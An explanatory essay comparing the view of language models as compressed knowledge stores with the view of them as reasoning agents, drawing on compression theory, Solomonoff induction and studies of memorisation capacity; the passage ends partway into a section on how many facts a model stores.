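# Are language models compressed knowledge stores or cognitive agents?

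## What the two descriptions claim

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting it one small piece at a time. Such models run chatbots like ChatGPT, and people also use them to write software, translate and solve mathematical problems. Researchers disagree about what kind of thing they are. On the *knowledge-store account*, a language model is best described as a compressed record of its training text, which users query with prompts. On the *agent account*, it is best described as a system that reasons and acts on beliefs and goals.

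Someone who thinks of a language model as a knowledge store will expect it to do well on subjects people have written a lot about and badly on others. Someone who thinks of it as an agent will expect it to cope with unfamiliar problems, and may also want to know what it is trying to do.

### How a language model works

A language model operates on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes the probability of each possible next token, written P(next token | all the tokens so far). *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) gives the example of "To be or not to", after which a model might assign the highest probability to "be". To generate a longer text, such as an essay, software picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again on the result, repeating these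 steps until the text is complete.

The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, or weights, which are the numbers in the network that training adjusts. Nearly all current models are transformers, networks that alternate between two types of layer. Attention layers carry information between tokens. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", for example, they can carry information from "class" into the numbers that represent "it". Feed-forward layers transform the numbers at each token's position separately.

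Training begins with pretraining, the largest stage. Developers run the network over a huge collection of websites, books, articles and code, compare its predictions with the tokens that came next, and adjust the parameters slightly to reduce the error. The result is a base model, which continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant or a problem solver. It usually includes fine-tuning, further training on a smaller, chosen set of data, such as prompts paired with good responses. Developers then train the model further using human rankings of alternative responses.

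A newer kind of post-training rewards correct answers. *(How) Do Reasoning Models Reason?* (Kambhampati, Stechly and Valmeekam, 2025) describes how DeepSeek trained its model R1 this way. The model generates several attempts at a question whose answer a program can check. Each attempt contains some intermediate text, called the *chain of thought*, and then a final answer. The program scores only the final answer, and training then makes the successful attempts more probable. The model produces the chain of thought the same way as any other text, token by token. Each token becomes part of the input for the tokens after it, so a model can in principle use its own output as scratch paper.

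Finally, most people now use a model inside a *harness*, the software around it that gives it tools, memory and repeated turns. A coding assistant that opens files, runs tests and tries again after a failure is a model in a harness.

### The model as a store

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang (2023) gave the knowledge-store account its best-known image in *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web*. He begins with a Xerox photocopier at a German construction company. A floor plan gave the areas of three rooms as 14.13, 21.11 and 17.42 square metres, but the copy labelled all three 14.13. To save space, the machine stored a single image for regions that looked alike, and it had used one image for all three labels. This is lossy compression, which discards information that can't be recovered from the copy.

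Chiang then imagines compressing all the text on the Web to one per cent of its original size. The compressed file would have to store statistical regularities instead of the words. Users could not find exact quotations by searching it, but they could ask questions and get the gist. In this analogy, a model's hallucinations, its confident false statements, are compression artifacts like the room labels. They are legible, and readers can detect them only by comparing them with the original.

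The same essay also contains an argument for the opposite view. The best way to compress a file of a million sums is probably to work out the rules of arithmetic and store a calculator program, which could then reproduce every sum in the file and solve any other. Chiang accepts this principle but denies that GPT-3, the model behind the original ChatGPT, had worked out those rules. It was almost always right on two-digit addition and subtraction but right only ten per cent of the time with five digits, and its mistakes suggested that it did not carry the one. Those results are weak evidence about today's models. The principle holds up better, because a compressor that goes far enough ends up storing procedures, which can produce answers that were not in the file.

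Chiang also said he would drop his analogy if models started to produce text good enough to train new models. Something close to this has happened. Kambhampati and colleagues report that fine-tuning a second model on the outputs of a model like R1 can close the gap between them, and sometimes the second model does better than the first. But a program has checked those outputs and discarded the wrong ones, so part of the improvement comes from the checker. The condition therefore holds for filtered output in fields where software can do the filtering, which is narrower than what Chiang had in mind.

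Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, prefers the term "approximate retrieval" for what language models do (*Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, 2024). Unlike a database, which indexes records and returns them exactly, a language model reconstructs a completion word by word from probabilities. It therefore cannot guarantee that it will return any complete record, and it naturally mixes records together, which accounts for both its apparent creativity and its fabrications. If this view is right, disguising a familiar problem should hurt performance even when the logic stays the same. To test this, his group gave models planning problems with the names of objects and actions changed. *Position* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) recommends treating models as approximate knowledge sources and using a separate program to verify their proposals.

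The knowledge-store view had to be extended to cover models trained on checked answers. Kambhampati and colleagues describe that training as compiling reasoning into retrieval. The base model makes many guesses, a checker picks out the correct ones, and training makes similar guesses more likely on the first attempt. Repeating the process extends it to longer problems. It can only start if the base model already gets at least one guess right, because otherwise the checker has nothing to select.

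According to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), Kambhampati said in July 2026 that these models are "somewhere in the middle" between pattern matching and reasoning, though closer to pattern matching. He compares the chain of thought to mumbling to oneself to jog one's memory, where the exact words hardly matter. This position is softer than his 2024 statement that he had seen no compelling reason to believe that models reason at all. It is also harder to test, because if training can stretch retrieval to cover ever longer problems, the result starts to look like what others call learning to solve them. His view remains distinct because it predicts a ceiling, the "inference horizon". Past that point accuracy should collapse, since the model has usually not learned the general algorithm.

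In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) class models with writing, print, libraries, markets and bureaucracies, all of which let people use information that others have gathered. Their main example is a market price, which condenses many details about production into one number that a buyer can act on without knowing those details. On this view, someone who asks a chatbot for a cover letter is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants. They contrast these technologies with intelligent agents, which perceive and act on a changing world, build new models of it, revise those models on new evidence and form new goals. They accept that an artificial system might one day do all this, but argue that making present designs larger will not produce such a system.

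One of its four authors, the statistician Cosma Shalizi, has put the case more bluntly. Shalizi (2025), in *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions*, describes prompting as conditioning: the output is a sample from the distribution of text that would follow the prompt. Models give sensible replies to prompts that appear nowhere in their training text because they smooth, that is, they treat different contexts as similar where the statistics warrant it. They have no beliefs, desires or intentions, he writes, and they do not reason or plan. Telling a model to be an agent only makes it produce the kind of text that follows a description of an agent. (The *character account* agrees that the model itself has no goals, but adds that it produces the behaviour of characters who do.)

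Farrell and Shalizi restated the position in a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, using the idea of a *coarse-graining*, a summary that keeps only the main features of something complex. Macaques, for example, use one when they track who would beat whom in a fight without remembering every encounter. Farrell and Shalizi argue that language models are neither more nor less than coarse-grainings of huge bodies of text, with some later processing.

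The cultural-technology view combines two claims. The first, that models put users in touch with other people's writing, is hard to dispute, though some philosophers object that models can also introduce names that no earlier author used. The second, that models do not reason or have goals, does not follow from the first, because a cultural technology can also compute. Shalizi's account of prompting is accurate, at least for a base model, but it would be equally accurate for a system that worked out the answer before assigning its probabilities. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the general mistake of inferring that a model only predicts tokens because developers trained it to predict tokens. Kelly, in *Beyond Pattern Matching*, compares this to calling a river gravity acting on water, which is true but does not explain the river's course.

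The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich (2024), in *What's Wrong with Large Language Models*, takes an intermediate view: a language model is a statistical model *of* a knowledge base, not a knowledge base itself. His example is a table that lists four well-known business figures by state, three in California and one in Oregon. Karen Lynch, who works in Rhode Island, is not in the table. A database asked where she works returns "Unknown", while a statistical model of the same table returns California with 75 per cent probability and Oregon with 25. The word "store" therefore needs correcting, since an ordinary store can report that an entry is missing. Dietterich's distinction also explains why a model's false answers tend to be typical ones.

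The sceptics in this group expect a model to succeed by interpolation on cases similar to its training examples, and to be unreliable beyond them. None of them thinks that a model is literally a table of memorised replies. Millière and Buckner point out that models reproduce some training passages word for word, but that their capacity for this is limited and they also produce text that appears nowhere in the training data.

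### The model as an agent

The boldest statement of the agent account is the "Whole Hog Thesis" of the philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) quotes them calling ChatGPT "a full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent" on a par with humans, one that can know, believe, desire and wonder. They argue from interpretation, saying that observers make sense of what a chatbot does by attributing a whole web of attitudes and abilities to it. But Farrell and colleagues observe that people talk just as naturally about markets and states as if they were agents. The argument therefore also needs a theory of mind on which successful interpretation shows more than a habit of speech.

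In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein ask first whether a model has internal representations of the world, and then whether it has stable dispositions to act. On most theories of belief and desire, a system needs both. Their conditions for representation include that internal states carry information about the world, cause the model's behaviour, and mirror the structure of what they represent. Researchers can check conditions like these by looking inside a network.

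In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) make their case about *language agents*, by which they mean language models wrapped in software that records observations, memories, plans and goals. Their main example is a set of simulated characters that Park and colleagues built in 2023 for a virtual town called Smallville. Each character begins with a written backstory that includes goals. The software logs what the character observes in a "memory stream", and the language model rates the memories for importance, draws general conclusions from them and writes a plan for the day, which can change in response to new events. One character, whose goal was to plan a Valentine's Day party, went around the whole town inviting people, asked what they would like to do and used their answers in the plan.

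On a dispositional theory, to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. On *interpretationism*, a system has beliefs and desires if and only if assuming that it has them explains its behaviour well. The party planner fits both theories well, because little besides the goal connects its many conversations. Interpretationists such as Daniel Dennett require the assumption to explain more than a purely physical description would, which is their reply to the objection that a thermometer would also qualify.

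However, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini identify the desire with a sentence in the memory stream that a human wrote. With a different backstory in the file, the same parameters will serve a different goal. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also say that a language model alone can neither form memories nor carry out long-term plans. So the example supports goals in the combined system but leaves open whether the model has any.

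### Reasoning without goals

The agent account therefore contains two claims, and the first can be true without the second. The *reasoning claim* is that the model computes conclusions it has not stored. The *goal claim* is that the model has beliefs and goals that explain what it does. A pocket calculator satisfies the reasoning claim when it multiplies two numbers that nobody has multiplied before, but it has no goals. Evidence that models solve new problems supports only the reasoning claim.

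The reasoning claim also sets a low standard. Kambhampati does not count spotting a shortcut to the right answer as reasoning unless the system can also establish from first principles that the answer is right. A model could meet the lower standard but not the higher one, and many disputes about "real" reasoning depend on which standard the speaker means. The knowledge-store account conflicts with the reasoning claim only if the store holds no procedures. A compressed store can hold procedures, as in Chiang's example of a calculator that serves as a compressed record of a million sums.

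### Weights, model and deployed system

People also misunderstand each other because "the model" can refer to three things. The weights are a file of numbers. A file doesn't infer or pursue anything, so "compressed record" suits it, as it would suit the calculator's program. The running model is those weights in operation, with a prompt and whatever chain of thought it has written so far. The deployed system is the running model plus its harness, with tools, saved memories, instructions and perhaps a program that checks the results.

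Chiang's analogy fits the weights best, while Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini are talking about a deployed system, so both views can be right. The direct conflict is over the model as it produces text, and there it is easy to credit the model with work done by other software. Both Kambhampati and Melanie Mitchell, a researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, told Quanta Magazine that the best systems work partly because ordinary software guides and verifies the output. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus, for instance, relies on the theorem-proving tool Lean. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI replied that his company's model solved an open research problem in geometry in May 2026 by its own chain of thought, without such help. Outsiders cannot fully check this, because OpenAI released only a rewritten summary of the chain of thought. People can also make the opposite mistake and judge a whole system by the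 limits of the model inside it. The complaint that models do not act on a changing world is fair to a bare model but much less fair to a coding agent that runs a test, reads the error message and changes its approach.

### What each account predicts

*Memorisation* is the information a model holds about particular training examples beyond what follows from general patterns. *Generalisation* is correct performance on cases that were not in the training data. Neither alone shows which account is right, since a reasoner also needs to remember facts, and a smoothed record can also yield correct answers for new cases close to old ones.

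Farrell and colleagues state that models should be most accurate in common situations and least accurate in rare or entirely new ones, which forms part of the knowledge-store column below. Most of the other entries are inferences from the accounts, and a defender could dispute some of them. The goal claim makes a distinctive prediction only about long tasks. The two accounts predict nearly the same results for common facts, so the comparison depends mostly on altered and new problems.

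| Case | Knowledge-store account | Reasoning claim | Goal claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common facts | Accurate, because many documents repeat them | Accurate, but recall is no evidence of reasoning | No distinct prediction |
| Rare facts | Often wrong, with a typical answer in place of "unknown" | Often wrong, unless the fact follows from others that the model holds | No distinct prediction |
| Altered problems (same logic, new names or wording) | Accuracy drops as the problem looks less familiar | Accuracy mostly holds, because the same procedure still works | No distinct prediction |
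| New problems | Success close to the training examples, failure further away or at greater length | Success wherever a learned procedure applies, including on longer cases | No distinct prediction |
| Long tasks | Drift, unless the prompt or the harness keeps restating the aim | Long runs of correct steps, with nothing implied about what they are for | Steady pursuit of one end despite obstacles and changes of wording |

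## What follows from the mathematics of compression

The connection between prediction and compression is a mathematical fact, whereas Chiang's blurry JPEG is an analogy. Anyone with a program that assigns probabilities to the next token can use it to compress text, and better predictions give smaller files. This is the strongest support for the knowledge-store account.

### Prediction and code length

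In 1948 the mathematician Claude Shannon showed that the most efficient code uses about −log₂ p bits for an item of probability p. A token that the model assigned a probability of 1/2 takes one bit, and a token assigned 1/1,000 takes about ten. *Arithmetic coding* is a practical method that comes within two bits of this ideal for a whole message.

*Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss et al., 2023) describes how arithmetic coding works with a language model. The sender and receiver have the same model and start with the range from 0 to 1. The sender divides this range among all possible first tokens, in proportion to the probabilities the model assigns them, and keeps only the part for the actual first token. The sender then divides that part among the possible second tokens in the same way, and so on to the end of the text. Finally, the sender transmits a binary number inside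 the last part. The receiver runs the model, makes the same divisions and reads off each token by checking which part contains the number.

Suppose a text has four tokens, to which the model gives probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/2. The first token is assigned the upper half of the range from 0 to 1, and each later token the bottom of what is left. The range shrinks to 0.5–1, then to 0.5–0.625, 0.5–0.515625 and 0.5–0.5078125. The final range is 1/128 wide, and the seven binary digits 1000000 are enough to identify it. The tokens take 1 + 2 + 3 + 1 = 7 bits. Without a model, a code that treated all 50,000 tokens of a typical vocabulary as equally likely would use 15.6 bits per token, or 62 bits in total.

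The length of the compressed text is therefore the sum of −log₂ P(token | earlier tokens) over all its tokens. In pretraining, developers minimise the average of this quantity, which they call the loss. (They usually use natural logarithms, which changes only the unit.) So the loss is a *code length*, the average number of bits per token needed to write the text using the model, and pretraining is a search for a good compressor.

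The equivalence also means that a compressor can be used to predict. If adding a letter to a text makes the compressed file only slightly longer, the compressor in effect assigns that letter a high probability. Delétang and colleagues used this to turn gzip, an ordinary file compressor, into a generator. They gave it the left half of each row of pixels in a photograph and had it fill in the right half. The result was much noisier than the language model's attempt, and neither was coherent.

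Arithmetic coding is lossless because the transmitted bits supply whatever information the model lacks, so the receiver recovers every token, however badly the model predicted it. Chiang, by contrast, was describing what a user can recover from the model alone.

### How well language models compress

Delétang and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, tested compressors on a gigabyte each of English Wikipedia, greyscale patches of photographs, and speech from audiobooks. Their largest model was Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained mainly on websites, books and code. They also trained small transformers on Wikipedia alone. The table gives the compressed size as a percentage of the original, so lower is better. PNG and FLAC are standard formats for images and sound.

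| Compressor | Text | Images | Speech | Text, with the parameters counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 32.3 | 70.7 | 36.4 | 32.3 |
| LZMA2 (used by 7zip) | 23.0 | 57.9 | 29.9 | 23.0 |
| PNG | 42.9 | 58.5 | 32.2 | 42.9 |
| FLAC | 89.5 | 61.9 | 30.9 | 89.5 |
| Small transformer (3.2 million parameters) | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 | 17.7 |
| Chinchilla (70 billion parameters) | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 | 14,008.3 |

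(The paper's abstract gives Chinchilla better figures for images and speech, 43.4 and 16.4 per cent, than its table of results.)

The results for images and speech are hard to explain as retrieval. Delétang and colleagues think it possible but unlikely that the training text contained some encoded images or recordings. Chinchilla also worked on pieces of only 2,048 bytes, with no memory of earlier pieces, and it compressed better the further it got into each one. It was apparently finding regularities early in a piece and using them to predict the rest. The small transformer had not learned to do this, and its output for images was more than twice the size of the originals. Chinchilla's generalisation is modest, because neighbouring pixels usually have similar brightness and a system can exploit that without anything most people would call reasoning.

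The last column covers the case where the receiver doesn't already have the model. Chinchilla takes up 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so sending it with one gigabyte of text makes the package 140 times larger than the text. The model's size matters less for larger files. At the rates in the table, the package including Chinchilla would become smaller than LZMA2's output after about 950 gigabytes of similar text. With their small transformers, Delétang and colleagues found that each dataset size has a best model size, beyond which extra parameters add more bytes than they save.

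Two people who both have the model can send each other compressed text without counting the parameters towards its size. Anyone who claims that the model is a compressed version of its training text must count them, because the parameters would then be the compressed file. But two bytes per parameter is only the storage they take up, which may be far more than the information in them needs.

### What a model discards

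Lossy compressors such as MP3 save space by dropping details that listeners are unlikely to notice. *Learning Is Forgetting* (Conklin, Hosking and colleagues, 2026) argues that language models are best understood as lossy compressors too, and uses a theory called the information bottleneck to measure what the models drop.

The theory describes a system that turns an input X into an internal representation Z, and then uses Z to predict an output Y. For a language model, X is the preceding text, Z is the set of numbers in the network's layers as it reads, and Y is the text that follows. The theory uses *mutual information*, the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. I(X;Z) is the information that the representation keeps about the input, and I(Y;Z) is the information that it holds about the output. The best lossy representation minimises

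I(X;Z) − β · I(Y;Z),

where β sets how much predictive information is worth relative to the space it takes up. A system with a very low β throws everything away, while a system with a very high β keeps every detail that could help with prediction.

Conklin and colleagues followed the training of OLMo2 7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, using copies its developers had published from many points in the process. The network first gained information about the output. Then, as the loss levelled off, it entered a much longer phase in which it lost information about the input and moved towards the theoretical limit, where every bit kept about the input helps to predict the output. A version with 32 billion parameters behaved similarly, but one with 1 billion wavered after completing the first phase and drifted slowly away from the limit.

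These measurements are approximate because they come from 10,000 text samples and mostly use no more than three or four tokens of context. Conklin and colleagues also use a simplified limit, the line where I(X;Z) equals I(Y;Z), but acknowledge that the true limit is generally stricter. Earlier researchers found the same two phases in small image classifiers, but others then found networks that generalised well without the second phase.

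For each of 47 models, Conklin and colleagues estimated how much its internal representations revealed about whether human raters had preferred or rejected a response. This "preference information" had a rank correlation of 0.76 with the models' average scores on six benchmarks, which cover knowledge, mathematics, reasoning and following instructions. Closeness to optimal compression, a separate quantity, had a correlation of 0.52 with the average scores. So benchmark scores were more strongly correlated with the preference information a model kept than with how efficiently it compressed. Neither correlation shows causation. Developers who put more effort into post-training, for example, might raise both preference information and benchmark scores.

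These results also don't directly show that a model is a blurry copy of the Web, because I(X;Z) concerns the passage the model is currently reading. When I(X;Z) falls, the network carries forward fewer details of that passage, which is different from losing a document it saw in training. A person solving a word problem about a train also ignores the train's colour. Under both accounts, we would expect a model to discard irrelevant input.

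### How short a description of a model can be

File size is a poor measure of how much a network has absorbed from its training data. Engineers can round each parameter to about 4 bits with little harm, but the file size still grows with the number of parameters. A network with a billion parameters would have a large file even if it had trained on only three sentences and so had learned almost nothing.

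An older method called prequential coding avoids sending the parameters. The sender and the receiver start with identical untrained networks. The sender uses its network to compress the first batch of training text, and after the receiver has decoded the batch, both train their networks on it. They repeat this for every batch, and at the end the receiver has an exact copy of the trained network. But the message has to include the entire training text, even the parts that no model could have predicted or learned from.

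Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, shorten the message by replacing the real text with text that the network generates itself. They use two networks. The *student* is the one they want to describe. The *teacher* trains on real data and stays slightly ahead. Each step goes as follows:

1. The sender and the receiver use the same random seed to draw the same numbered list of candidate batches from the student.
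2. The sender picks one candidate, using a rule that makes the chosen batches statistically equivalent to samples from the teacher.
3. The sender transmits only the number of that candidate.
4. Both sides train their copies of the student on the chosen batch, so that the copies stay identical.

The receiver never needs the teacher. Each step takes roughly KL(Q‖P) bits, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between teacher and student. This is the average of log₂(Q/P) over samples from the teacher, where Q and P are the probabilities the teacher and student assign to a sample. If the divergence is 10 bits, the sender has to search about a thousand candidates and uses about 10 bits to identify the chosen one. If the two networks assign the same probabilities, the first candidate will do and the message is only a few bits long.

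The length of the code does not depend on the number of parameters, because the receiver rebuilds them by repeating the training, and the message contains only the choices that guided it. The sender also does not have to encode the randomness in the training text, because any typical batch works as well as the real one.

For models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that makes efficient use of computing power, the code came to about 1 bit per parameter, or about a twentieth of a bit per training token. Other researchers have measured higher capacities, about 2 bits per parameter for facts and 3.6 for random strings. In the experiments with 100-million-parameter models, writing out the real text took between ten and a hundred times as many bits per token as the student's code. So the student cannot contain a full copy of the text, even in compressed form. It could still contain some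 passages word for word, since its bits need not be spread evenly across the text.

Qiu and colleagues also found that larger models can have shorter descriptions. When they compared models at the same loss, the code became shorter as the number of parameters grew a hundredfold. Averaging the predictions of several models had a similar effect. Larger models learn more from each example, so the teacher has to correct them less. Qiu and colleagues point out that part of the gain comes from the extra computation the receiver does to run a larger network.

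A short description also comes with a guarantee about new data. There are at most 2ᴸ different models with codes of L bits, so if L is small compared with the number of training examples, it is unlikely that one of them fits the examples by luck. In the simplest version of the theorem, the gap between the average error on the training examples and on new ones is at most about

Δ · √((L · ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n),

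where n is the number of independent examples, Δ is the largest possible error on one example and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. With a related formula for text, Qiu and colleagues obtained guarantees that became stronger as models grew. When they instead trained a model repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, the code kept growing and the guarantee was strongest after about one pass, as one would expect if the model had begun to memorise.

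The guarantee is evidence against pure memorisation, but it applies only to new text from the same source as the training text. The two accounts make different predictions about a familiar puzzle with all its names changed, and the guarantee does not cover that case.

The method has other limits. It measures the student, which only approximates the teacher. The search for candidates takes so long that nobody would send a large model this way, and the method calculates the length of the message without constructing it. It also counts information that the student learned early and later forgot, so the true content may be even smaller.

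### From compression to storage

A short description does not show what kind of thing it describes. The sizes can be calculated for Chiang's example of arithmetic. There are a million sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 999. The largest answer is 1,998, so each answer needs 11 bits, and a table of all of them takes about 11 million bits, or nearly 1.4 megabytes. A program for addition takes a few hundred bytes and could replace the whole table.

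Answers near 999 are more common than answers near 0 or 1,998, but a code that exploited only those frequencies would still need about 10.7 bits per answer. Nearly all the saving comes from having the procedure. Other text that follows rules, such as computer code or the moves in a chess game, allows similar savings.

We therefore can't infer from compression that a language model is a store, at least if a store is a collection of records. We can't infer that it reasons either. Suppose one network contains the full table and another contains the procedure. Both predict every sum from 0 to 999 with certainty, so their losses are identical and we can't tell from the loss which network is which.

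Even the length of the shortest description cannot distinguish a network that adds from one that looks up sums in a table. The network with the table also has a very short description, because a sender could transmit the addition program with an instruction to use it to fill in the table. A short description limits how much information a network contains, but the network may still use that information in the form of a table. Telling the two networks apart requires testing them on larger numbers or examining their internal computations.

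We can conclude even less from the derivation about whether language models have goals. The program gzip also compresses text, and nobody thinks it has goals. The equivalence between loss and code length also holds only for training a model to predict a given text. Training that rewards correct answers has a different objective, although some researchers extend the compression view to whole agent systems.

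### Statistics or programs

Some researchers think the theory can be extended to show that language models compress by finding programs. They compare models with an ideal predictor that the mathematician Ray Solomonoff devised in the 1960s.

*Solomonoff induction* considers every possible program for a universal computer, one that can run any program. It keeps those whose output begins with the sequence observed so far, x, and gives each a weight of 2^(−length), with the length in bits. Every extra bit halves a program's weight. The total is

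M(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p), over all programs p whose output begins with x.

The prediction for the next symbol y is M(xy)/M(x), the share of the weight held by programs that print y next. After 01010101, for example, a short program that repeats "01" forever far outweighs a longer one that prints those eight digits and then switches to something else.

Delétang and colleagues show that this predictor's code for any sequence, however long, exceeds that of any other computable predictor by at most the length of the other predictor's program. The excess per symbol therefore shrinks towards zero as the sequence grows. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) notes that this holds even against a predictor that uses the true process behind the data. No computer can calculate M(x) exactly, so any real system can only approximate it.

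Young and Witbrock (2024), in *Transformers As Approximations of Solomonoff Induction*, hypothesise that transformers approximate Solomonoff induction better than any other existing method of predicting sequences, and discuss evidence on both sides. Wan and Mei (2025), in *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction*, claim to have proved a connection between language models and Solomonoff induction. For any text, they construct a program from the trained model, the arithmetic code for the text, the number of decoding steps and a random seed for continuing it. This program prints the text, so its weight counts towards M(x). A model with a lower loss gives a shorter code, and so a larger weight. Wan and Mei conclude that training approximates Solomonoff's weighting of programs and that predicting the next token approximates his induction.

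The proof by Wan and Mei gives no reason to think that the network itself contains programs that generated the data. They build the model's parameters into the universal computer. The theory allows any choice of universal computer, but this one assumes from the start that the parameters add nothing to the length of the program. Counted as part of the program, Chinchilla's 140 gigabytes would add more than a trillion bits. The construction would also work with a much cruder predictor, such as a count of how often each letter occurs, though the codes would be longer.

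Wan and Mei show that a better model raises a lower limit on M(x), but that limit can still be far from the true value, as *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim, 2026) points out. According to Zenil and colleagues, a later version of the proof simply assumes that the limit is close to the true value.

Zenil and colleagues base their own objection on the training objective. The expected loss equals the entropy of the data, which no model can reduce, plus the divergence between the data's probabilities and the model's predictions. The loss is therefore lowest when the two match. This calculation does not list candidate programs or favour short ones. Other researchers have trained networks on the output of randomly generated programs to teach them universal prediction, but Zenil and colleagues argue that the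 program structure in that work comes from the choice of data.

One experiment used 48 short sequences, each generated by a hidden rule, to test the difference between compressing a sequence and finding its rule. A statistical method called context-tree weighting predicted the next digit much better than a small transformer, but it was no better at continuing the sequence further, where both were close to chance. Methods that searched a list of possible rules did better, and the best averaged 75 per cent accuracy. These results support the claim that good compression need not involve finding the rule. They are weak evidence about language models, though, because the transformer was tiny and saw only 16 digits of each sequence, while the rule-searching methods had a list that contained the correct rule. The best method gave all the rules on its list equal weight, so its success did not come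 from a preference for short programs.

Zenil and colleagues also tested 26 language models with between 0.8 and 35 billion parameters. The models predicted the next digit in sequences of 0, 1 and 2. The researchers compared them with a simple code that predicts each digit only from how often it has appeared. A mixture of predictors that gives this code a weight of one tenth never needs more than log₂ 10 = 3.32 extra bits to encode a sequence, because it always assigns at least a tenth of the simple code's probability. Every language model exceeded this limit on its worst sequence of 24 digits. The best model needed 4.5 bits more than the simple code, the median 36.5 and the worst 128. On longer sequences, the gap levelled off at about 7 to 13 bits for three models and kept growing for three others.

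The threshold of 3.32 bits depends on giving the simple code a weight of one tenth, as Zenil and colleagues acknowledge. A mixture that gave it a smaller weight could fall further behind and still be of the right kind, and the three models that settled behaved that way. Those three did worst on random digits, which are unlike most of what people write. The researchers also discarded any probability that a model gave to tokens other than the three digits, which in one case was up to 83 per cent of the total. So the experiment counts against the claim that these models closely approximate Solomonoff's predictor, but it doesn't measure how many procedures they have learned.

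Zenil and colleagues accept that a network may learn algorithms, and argue only that training to predict text does not guarantee it. They also exempt some of the newest systems, such as Fable and Astra, which they describe as combining neural networks with symbolic methods. The dispute is therefore narrower than their paper's title suggests, and the reasoning claim remains open. A network that had learned to add numbers of any length but nothing else would be a very poor approximation to Solomonoff induction, but it would still compute sums it had never stored.

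## How much text and how many facts a model stores

A network that predicts well may contain a table, a procedure or some of both. Researchers can estimate how large a table a network can hold by training it on data without patterns and measuring how much it retains.

### Measuring capacity with random strings

When a model completes a passage from its training data, it may have stored the passage or worked out how it continues. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, give the example of the question "What is 2¹⁰⁰?", which a model could get right either way. They therefore define memorisation by code length. A reference model stands for general knowledge of the language, and the memorised part of a passage is whatever the trained model saves beyond that:

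memorised bits = max(0, log₂(P_trained / P_reference)),

where the two P's are the probabilities that the models give the passage. If the reference model needs 200 bits for a passage and the trained model needs 150, the trained model has memorised 50 bits of it.

To measure capacity, Morris and colleagues trained models on strings with no patterns to generalise from. Each string had 64 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so a token takes 11 bits to encode and a string takes 704. Because no string helps to predict another, a model that can encode a training string in fewer than 704 bits must have stored information about it.

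*How much can language models memorize?* reports an experiment that trained small transformers (100,000 to 20 million parameters) on larger and larger sets of strings and totalled the bits each model saved in encoding them. The models memorised the small sets completely. As the sets grew, the total levelled off at a limit that depended on the size of the model. A network with 6.86 million parameters stopped at about 25 million bits, the content of some 36,000 strings. Across model sizes, the limit was about 3.6 bits per parameter, a figure that the 2026 version of the paper keeps.

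Using 32 bits for each parameter instead of 16 raised the average amount stored only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the extra bits stored no additional data. The measured average is a lower limit on capacity, since training may not find the best way to store information. One model that retained about 3.6 million bits of smaller datasets retained only 1.98 million bits of the largest, which had eight million strings. The number of training steps was the same, so the model saw each string in the largest dataset less often. Morris and colleagues expect that more passes through the data would have closed the gap.

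### What happens when real text exceeds capacity

The same group then trained models on web text with duplicates removed. The models memorised small datasets. Once a dataset held more information than a model could store, the model memorised less of each passage and predicted new text better. Its predictions got worse just before that point and improved quickly just after it, a pattern known as double descent. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model with no room left for separate passages has to share information between them, and that this shared information helps it predict new text.

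When given the first 32 tokens of a training passage, models trained on very small datasets always produced the rest. Models trained on large datasets completed training passages about as often as passages they had never seen, so they succeeded because the text was predictable, not because they had stored it.

This may give the wrong impression of the order in which a model learns. Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026), in *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models*, trained small transformers on six-word sentences from an artificial language with 60 words in six categories. The grammar fixed which category could follow which. A model would need 35.44 bits for a sentence if it had learned nothing, and 20.93 if it had learned the grammar perfectly but no particular sentences. It could get below 20.93 bits only by memorizing individual sentences.

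Early in training, the models learned the grammar, and their code lengths for familiar and new sentences fell together towards 20.93 bits. Much later, the two larger models fell below that level on familiar sentences and got worse on new ones, while the smallest stayed close to it.

Morris and colleagues compared models after long training on datasets of different sizes, whereas Wang and colleagues followed single models through training. Both results can be true, because a network can learn general patterns from the start and still memorise a dataset that is small enough for it to store, if it trains for long enough. But Wang and colleagues give good reason to doubt that a model must reach its storage capacity before it can generalise at all. The language they used, however, is far more regular than English, which may make the general pattern unusually easy to find.

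### Capacity for facts

Random strings are a poor stand-in for the knowledge people ask models for. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2025) instead trained models on controlled datasets of facts, each written as a triple such as (USA, capital, Washington D.C.), and estimated how many bits of knowledge the models had stored. The number of bits in a fact depends on how many answers are possible. For example, if the person's name is already known, a birthday without the year is one of 365 days and contains about 8.5 bits.

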